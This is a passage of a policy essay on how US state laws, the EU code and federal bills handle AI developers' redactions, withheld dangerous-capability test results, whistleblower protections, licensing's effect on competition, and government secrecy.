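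These clauses require companies to justify their redactions. That improves on OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report, which cited competition and safety together for everything it left out. But a company need only give reasons "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so it can be vague whenever an explanation would reveal the secret. Trade secrecy is also sufficient grounds on its own, so a company may legally remove a passage purely to stay ahead of its rivals, as long as the passage is a trade secret and removing it is necessary.

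None of the three laws lets an official simply order a company to restore a redacted passage, or gives officials an automatic right to read what it removed. A state attorney general who thought a redaction unnecessary could sue the company for failing to publish a compliant document. A court would then decide, presumably after seeing the full text, which is why the five-year rule matters. But the attorney general would have to suspect that the redaction was unnecessary without having read the removed text.

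Illinois' auditor is in a better position, because the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles her to the unredacted version of everything the company publishes under the law. The redaction rules are among the requirements she audits, so she could report that the company shouldn't have removed a passage. However, the company may redact her report, on the same grounds, before the public or state officials see it. It may also forbid her to take notes or remove documents. The company chooses and pays her, though her fee can't depend on the result and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The law doesn't define a financial interest, so it's unclear whether this rule would exclude a firm like Accenture, which earns money from selling Claude.

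The European code has roughly the opposite strengths. Signatories must give the AI Office their safety documents unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. Officials can therefore catch a company that cuts bad news from the public version by claiming it is dangerous to publish. But signatories have to publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. Independent researchers may therefore have less to read in Europe than in California.

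### A withheld test result in California

Suppose a large developer tests whether a new model can help make a dangerous virus. The model gives expert-level help in 9 of 30 trials with safeguards off, and refuses all 30 times with them on. The company releases the model but would prefer not to publish the numbers.

A company first has to decide whether a result concerns a catastrophic risk. SB 53 excludes risks from information that anyone could already get elsewhere in much the same form. The rule is sensible, but the company makes the initial judgement. If it concludes that the model's help went beyond public sources, its report must summarise the assessment and the results.

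The company might write that the model passed its threshold for biological risk and that safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level. This summary omits the 9 successes, but because the company has arguably redacted nothing, it doesn't have to explain the omission. The summary also leaves out the number readers need to judge the safeguards. Thirty refusals in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10%, so the evidence is much weaker than the summary suggests.

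A more open company might include the whole test report and black out the task and the scores. It would then have to describe and justify the redactions. The task could be an information hazard, but it is hard to see how a score of "9 of 30" would help anyone make a virus, so a reader could reasonably ask why the company had removed it. The clause makes more work for a company that publishes a redacted report than for one that publishes a short summary. The same problem arose in METR's May review of Anthropic's risk report.

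If the company instead wrote that its tests had raised no concerns, it would probably break the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It could defend itself by showing that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable in the circumstances, but its own test results would make that difficult.

Finally, if the company keeps the model for its own staff, it publishes no report on the model. The worrying test result might reach the Office of Emergency Services in a confidential summary, which the company can send on any reasonable schedule it chooses. From January 2027 the office must publish a yearly report, but the report must cover only incidents, which do not include worrying test results.

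### Whistleblowers

In most of these situations, the state would need someone inside the company to report the problem. In June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies have financial incentives to avoid effective oversight and only weak obligations to share what they know about risks, as a California State Assembly committee noted that year.

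SB 53 prohibits a developer from punishing or silencing an employee who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, and may report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to address the problem. Contracts can't take this right away. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

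In the virus example, a member of the testing team could take the full results to the attorney general, whatever the company had redacted. But the special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who came across the results by chance would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The special protection also doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or outside researchers. Tom Cunningham's complaint that OpenAI was holding back economic research would not have qualified, because unemployment doesn't meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk.

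The report also stays secret from the public after it reaches the state. The attorney general may share it with legislators or other agencies and must publish anonymised totals each year from 2027. Officials can therefore learn what a company has kept secret and investigate it, but the public may never hear about it.

Illinois has similar protections, although its AI law does not repeat California's rule on the burden of proof. New York's original act protected contractors as well as employees, but the 2026 amendment removed the whole section, leaving both to rely on general employment law.

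### The bills in Congress

The state laws make companies explain how they judge hazards, but the companies set their own thresholds. Three federal proposals would give the government a much larger role in judging hazards. None had become law by 4 December 2026, when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

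The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Independent verification organisations would assess models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed the original version in July with Democratic support. The revised bill comes from Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Obernolte has not formally signed on.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent verifiers, but it would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff had argued in September for putting independent monitors inside AI companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he welcomed the companies' support for such monitors but wanted a law that would bind every company.

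The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would go further by placing government evaluators inside the companies to test models against government standards before the companies used them internally or released them. Testing before internal use matters because the disclosure laws are weakest there. The government could also limit how fast a company's models improve. Hashim and colleagues consider the Act the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

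Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the policy group Fathom, backed FRONTIER in a press release carried by Capitol Releases, arguing that a competitive market of verifiers can keep up with the technology but rigid rules can't. He may be right, but verifiers who compete for a company's business have a reason to be lenient, unless the regulator assigns them or can disqualify those who approved models that later did harm.

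Without waiting for Congress, the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. This measure and the bills would weaken companies' control over release decisions, but none of the powers Hashim and colleagues describe would force a company to share a model or finding it wanted to withhold.

### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

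Critics argue that regulation entrenches the companies it is supposed to restrain, because compliance has fixed costs, such as lawyers, auditors and staff to write reports. If these came to $5 million a year, they would take 1% of the revenue of a company that earned $500 million, but 0.025% at one that earned $20 billion. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would hurt start-ups. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 the month before. Schiff welcomed the companies' support for regulation, but it could also be a sign that they expect to benefit.

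The usual reply is that the rules exempt small companies from most duties. In California, a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue only has to publish basic facts about a model (such as its release date and intended uses), report serious incidents, respect whistleblowers and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York exempts academic research at its universities. The original FRONTIER Act also scaled its requirements to a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

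This reply is convincing for disclosure laws. A company that can pay for a frontier training run can afford to write a summary of its tests, and smaller rivals can learn from the frameworks that large companies publish. The reply is less convincing for licensing, because a three-month wait for approval hurts a newcomer with one product and little cash more than a company with ten products already on sale. The effect of licensing would depend largely on how quickly the regulator worked and whether former lab employees wrote its standards.

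SB 53 also includes a small, direct remedy for concentration through plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers and others cheaper access to computing power. This provision takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

### Government secrecy

The other main criticism is that officials may keep as much from the public as the companies did. All three states exempt incident reports and summaries of internal risks from public-records requests. The California Legislature justified this by finding that releasing such documents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a fair reason to keep a report of an unfixed flaw secret temporarily, but the exemption has no expiry date.

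The sharpest dispute is over the White House's unpublished voluntary framework for testing advanced models. In early September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right urged the White House to release it (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Without it, outsiders can't tell whether officials treat all companies alike.

Defenders of government secrecy can point out that officials don't profit from sales of a model, and that courts and legislators can investigate them. Some tests have to stay secret so that companies can't train their models on the questions, but that doesn't justify secrecy here because the participating companies receive the details. Secrecy could still keep useful information from attackers and hostile states. The White House could instead remove the passages that would help them, explain why and publish the rest,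 as California already expects companies to do.

Federal secrecy can also weaken the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If such a contract required the developer to keep its test results confidential, California might be unable to make the developer publish even a summary.
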